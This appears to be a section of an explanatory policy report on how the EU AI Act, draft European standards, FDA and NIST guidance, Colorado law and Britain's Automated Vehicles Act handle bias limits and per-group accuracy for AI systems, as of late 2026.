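Rare injuries are much harder to measure. As the robotaxi figures showed, comparing crashes with cyclists can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and comparing crashes with cyclists of a particular age would take far more. A regulator can't verify a no-risk-transfer rule for such groups before a product goes on sale. But it can test the detector on those groups beforehand, approve the product provisionally, and require the company to report injuries by group as the miles accumulate.

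## Who sets the limits: what standards and laws require at the end of 2026

Laboratories can already check whether a system reaches 85% accuracy for each of a dozen groups, but the main AI laws and standards in the European Union, the United States and Britain don't require that. Most call for companies to measure or report their results by group, but let the companies decide which results are good enough.

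### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring, lending and education, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

The current rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require providers to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the groups the system will affect.

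Representative data can still include too few people from a small group, and Article 10 doesn't specify how many are needed. In Li and colleagues' street photographs, about 3% of the people with an age label were children. A test of 1,000 people with the same mix would include about 30 children. Checking that a detector finds at least 85% of children takes roughly 280 children, even if the detector finds 90%. The provider would need to include about 9,500 people with that mix or add extra pictures of children.

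The article might still have exposed the fault in the hospital software, because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Someone who had to write down that a patient's costs represent the patient's need for care might have questioned that assumption.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider declares in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what providers must document for the authorities, including accuracy overall and for specific groups. The provider of Version 1 of the detector would therefore have to report 97% for group A, 77% for group B and 95% overall. Neither provision specifies whether 77% is acceptable.

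The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, comes closest to setting a minimum for each group. The risk remaining after precautions must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. If a provider lists "fails to detect a child" as a separate hazard, good results for adults can't make up for bad ones for children. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act therefore requires thresholds, but the provider chooses them and decides how finely to divide the hazards.

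No company has to comply with these articles yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the requirements for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

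The amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data to test for bias. Under the original Act, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Organisations that use those systems, and those that make or use other AI, now may too, but the new permission doesn't require them to look for bias. The Commission can also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers.

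Cars are largely outside the Act because they have separate EU safety laws. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. The articles on risk, data and accuracy therefore don't apply directly to pedestrian detectors in cars, although the evidence of a gap affecting children is especially strong for these detectors.

### The draft standard on bias

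Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a *harmonised standard*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, explains that companies may use another method, but that following a harmonised standard is the easiest.

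The Commission cited the first AI Act standard, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, as the letters "prEN" indicate. It opened for public comment in October, and the German standards body's edition, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated November. As Napolitano describes the draft, a provider must:

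- identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
- choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify the choice
- fix the tolerances before testing
- record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation

The draft therefore sets no common limit. A provider could choose a group minimum for one risk and parity for another, with whatever tolerance it can justify.

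The Charter's list includes sex, race, colour, language, disability and age, but not height or occupation. A provider who checked only the listed characteristics would overlook road workers in reflective clothing, whom some cars failed to detect in the IIHS tests.

Under the draft, a test must show that a system is acceptable, as in the pessimist's approach that Himmelreich and colleagues describe. This requirement doesn't protect small groups if the tolerance is lenient.

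Whether a tool passes can also depend on which measure the provider chooses. Napolitano imagines a tool that screens job applicants, where 50% of applicants with blue shoes and 20% of those with red shoes are qualified. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it passes under equalised odds. It fails under predictive parity, for the reason Chouldechova's formula gives, and under demographic parity, because it recommends 45% of blue-shoe applicants and 24% of red-shoe ones. The provider could defend equalised odds by arguing that qualified people deserve the same chance whatever their shoes, while a competitor could defend predictive parity by arguing that employers will otherwise learn to distrust recommendations of red-shoe applicants. Napolitano notes that the draft acknowledges this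 conflict between measures, but the draft leaves each provider to resolve it.

According to DIN, the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Bias in software like the hospital's, which met its specification by predicting cost, could fall outside that scope. The draft requires tests of the data and the output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so a provider could test the output against cost and never check how ill the patients were.

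### The draft standard on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is the draft standard that supports Article 9. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so, like the bias standard, it leaves the numerical limit to the provider. BSI, the British standards body, gives the same scope on its *AI Risk Management* page.

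The draft is dated May 2026, and its text could still change. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists the end of July as the deadline for public comments, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November.

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But an outside body usually reviews riskier medical devices before they go on sale. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI will instead assess their own systems, so the same rule gives them more freedom.

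The draft limits that freedom somewhat, because providers must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what experts currently accept as good practice. If most detectors on the market found 90% of children, a provider would struggle to justify one that found 75%. The requirement could work as a minimum that rises as technology improves, which is what supporters of parity want. But it depends on companies publishing their results by group, because otherwise nobody can tell what good practice is for children.

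The draft also has an annex on setting criteria for risks to fundamental rights and another on the evidence behind the criteria. Both are informative, meaning they offer guidance but add no requirements.

### International documents on bias

Standards bodies outside Europe are adopting ISO and IEC's technical report on measuring bias. Singapore has a 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) proposes an identical Indian standard. A technical report can't impose requirements, so this one contains no pass mark.

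CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the European version of a newer document on reducing bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that it is a technical specification, not a full standard, and that it avoids the contested questions of what counts as bias and how to correct it properly.

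The ISO/IEC standard on demographic groups in biometrics is more demanding because it requires a report by group. But it doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so a police force comparing two face recognition products would have to decide for itself how large a difference is acceptable.

### American guidance and state law

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers report a device's performance, with confidence intervals, for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, race and severity of disease. It also encourages them to publish a *model card*, a short summary of how a model works, how well it performs and what data the developer used. These cards could fill some of the gaps that Muralidharan and colleagues found in public documents about authorised devices.

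The draft sets no general minimum for a subgroup's performance and no maximum gap between subgroups. Manufacturers propose what counts as good performance for their device, and FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Reviewers can therefore reject a device that works badly for one group, but manufacturers can't look up what level of performance would lead to rejection.

Taylor reports that finalising this guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency's oximeter guidance, which contains specific limits, has a lower priority, so the FDA may finish this general request for subgroup results first. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI in the same fiscal year.

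NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. It asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It also warns that reducing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair. For example, a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

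American courts already use voluntary frameworks like NIST's to decide whether a company took reasonable care, even in states with no AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*. A company that never checked its results by group might therefore find it harder to defend itself if an injured person sued. But the framework sets no maximum gap between groups, so a court would have to judge for itself whether the company's results were good enough.

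Colorado's 2024 AI law required organisations that use high-risk AI to have a risk management programme in line with a framework such as NIST's. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as the first American law to do so. The law also required regular impact assessments, but it set no minimum or tolerance for any group. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the state has since revised its approach, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to what Colorado requires.

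### The test for automated vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make Britain's roads safer overall. The Act doesn't include the no-risk-transfer rule that the Law Commissions had recommended.

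Both aims concern overall safety. System X, the imaginary driving system that nearly halves injuries but raises children's risk by 75%, would achieve the second. Whether it achieved the first would depend on how assessors compared it with a careful driver. If they compared total injuries, the reduction for adults could outweigh the increase for children. If they compared its driving near children with a careful driver's, it might fail.

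The Act still allows ministers to put a no-risk-transfer rule into the principles. British equality law also requires them to consider the effects on groups such as disabled people and older people when they write the principles, but it doesn't require a particular result. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### What each instrument requires

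| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Who picks the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Report by group; acceptable risk for each hazard and overall | Provider |
| prEN 18283, on bias | Draft | A limit for each risk, which may be a minimum or parity | Provider |
| prEN 18228, on risk management | Draft | Criteria for acceptable risk | Provider |
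| ISO/IEC documents on measuring and treating bias | Published | Methods, with no pass mark | No number |
| ISO/IEC standard on biometrics and demographic groups | Published | Report by group | No number |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, top priority | Report by group | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews |
| FDA guidance on oximeters | Draft, second-tier priority | Overall limit and parity | FDA |
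| NIST framework | Published, voluntary | Evaluation of bias, with a record of results | Each organisation |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed; full scheme planned for 2027 | Overall safety | Ministers, through the safety principles |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Since revised | Risk management and impact assessments | Company |

Of these, only the oximeter guidance would set a common numerical limit on differences between groups, and none sets a common minimum for each group.

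### Should providers choose their own limits?

The best argument for letting providers choose is that a single numerical limit would have to suit too many uses. The AI Act's high-risk category covers exam marking, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, among many others. Demographic parity may suit the distribution of smoke alarms but not a test for a disease. Davis and Schmidt warn that a European standard could be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values.

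A mistake in a common limit also affects more products. The oximeter study showed that technical details of a rule can decide whether most devices pass. If a committee chose badly for every high-risk system in Europe, useful products of many kinds would fail. A provider's bad choice affects only its own product, and the provider can correct it without waiting years for a new standard.

However, the provider makes money from selling the product, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. Fixing the tolerance before the test is only a partial safeguard, because developers test their systems throughout development. A developer who already knows that the gap is about 12 points can set a tolerance of 15, write a plausible justification and pass the official test. An independent assessor might object, but most stand-alone high-risk systems won't have one. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias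 baked in* (2025) describes self-assessment as a result of industry lobbying. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) argues more broadly that providers are taking over from regulators in setting the standards for their own systems.

Products are also harder to compare when providers set their own limits. Two hiring tools could both follow the European standard even though one provider limited the gap in detection rates to 3 points and the other limited a different gap to 15. An employer choosing between them would need results for both on the same measures to know which treated applicants better.

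The public may never see those results. Napolitano points out that the bias profile goes to the authorities, and that people judged by a system have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. Outsiders then have to find the problem themselves, as the campaign group Global Witness did with job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for a preschool teacher advertisement and 6% for a mechanic advertisement, although neither targeted a sex. The French equalities regulator found in October 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta replied that its algorithm aims to reach the people most interested in an advertisement.

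Under the draft standard, a provider who agreed with Meta could choose a measure that compares only men and women with the same predicted interest in a job. The gap might then disappear from the bias profile, even if the predictions reflected old stereotypes. Discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to notice the problem before the law could be enforced.

The Act gives certain public bodies a right to this otherwise secret documentation. According to Mittelstadt, equality bodies named by their governments can obtain it when their work requires it, and can ask for further tests if the documentation isn't enough. This is a useful check on providers, since an equality body could question both the measure and the tolerance. But the body needs enough staff to do so and some reason to investigate one system among thousands.

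Critics also doubt that anyone in this process has the authority to decide what is fair. Davis and Schmidt write that standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide this themselves, but may be unable to get people with conflicting interests to agree. Standards bodies can avoid this problem by leaving the choice to providers, but a company has even less claim than a standards body to decide how much extra risk a group should accept.

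According to Mittelstadt, manufacturers play the central part in those committees, and civil society groups play a smaller one because they lack money and staff. Some do take part, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, which CEN-CENELEC reports proposed additions to the bias standard after seeing a working draft in March. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Better access to the committees would help critics influence the procedure, but the numbers would still come from providers.

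A regulator could also publish guidance on acceptable limits for particular uses. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the EU was still negotiating the law, recommended guidance from regulators, more involvement of the people affected, and an explicit weighing of costs and benefits. Providers could then depart from a suggested limit if they had a good reason, and an equality body could compare the limit they chose with the suggested one.

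The argument about context is strong for a standard that covers every high-risk system but much weaker for one that covers a single product. The FIDO Alliance sets numerical limits for fingerprint and face sensors, and the FDA has drafted them for oximeters. A committee writing a standard for pedestrian detectors could likewise set a minimum detection rate for children without deciding what fairness means in hiring. The need for flexibility also doesn't justify keeping the choice secret, because a provider can publish its measure, its tolerance and its results for each group without revealing how its model works.
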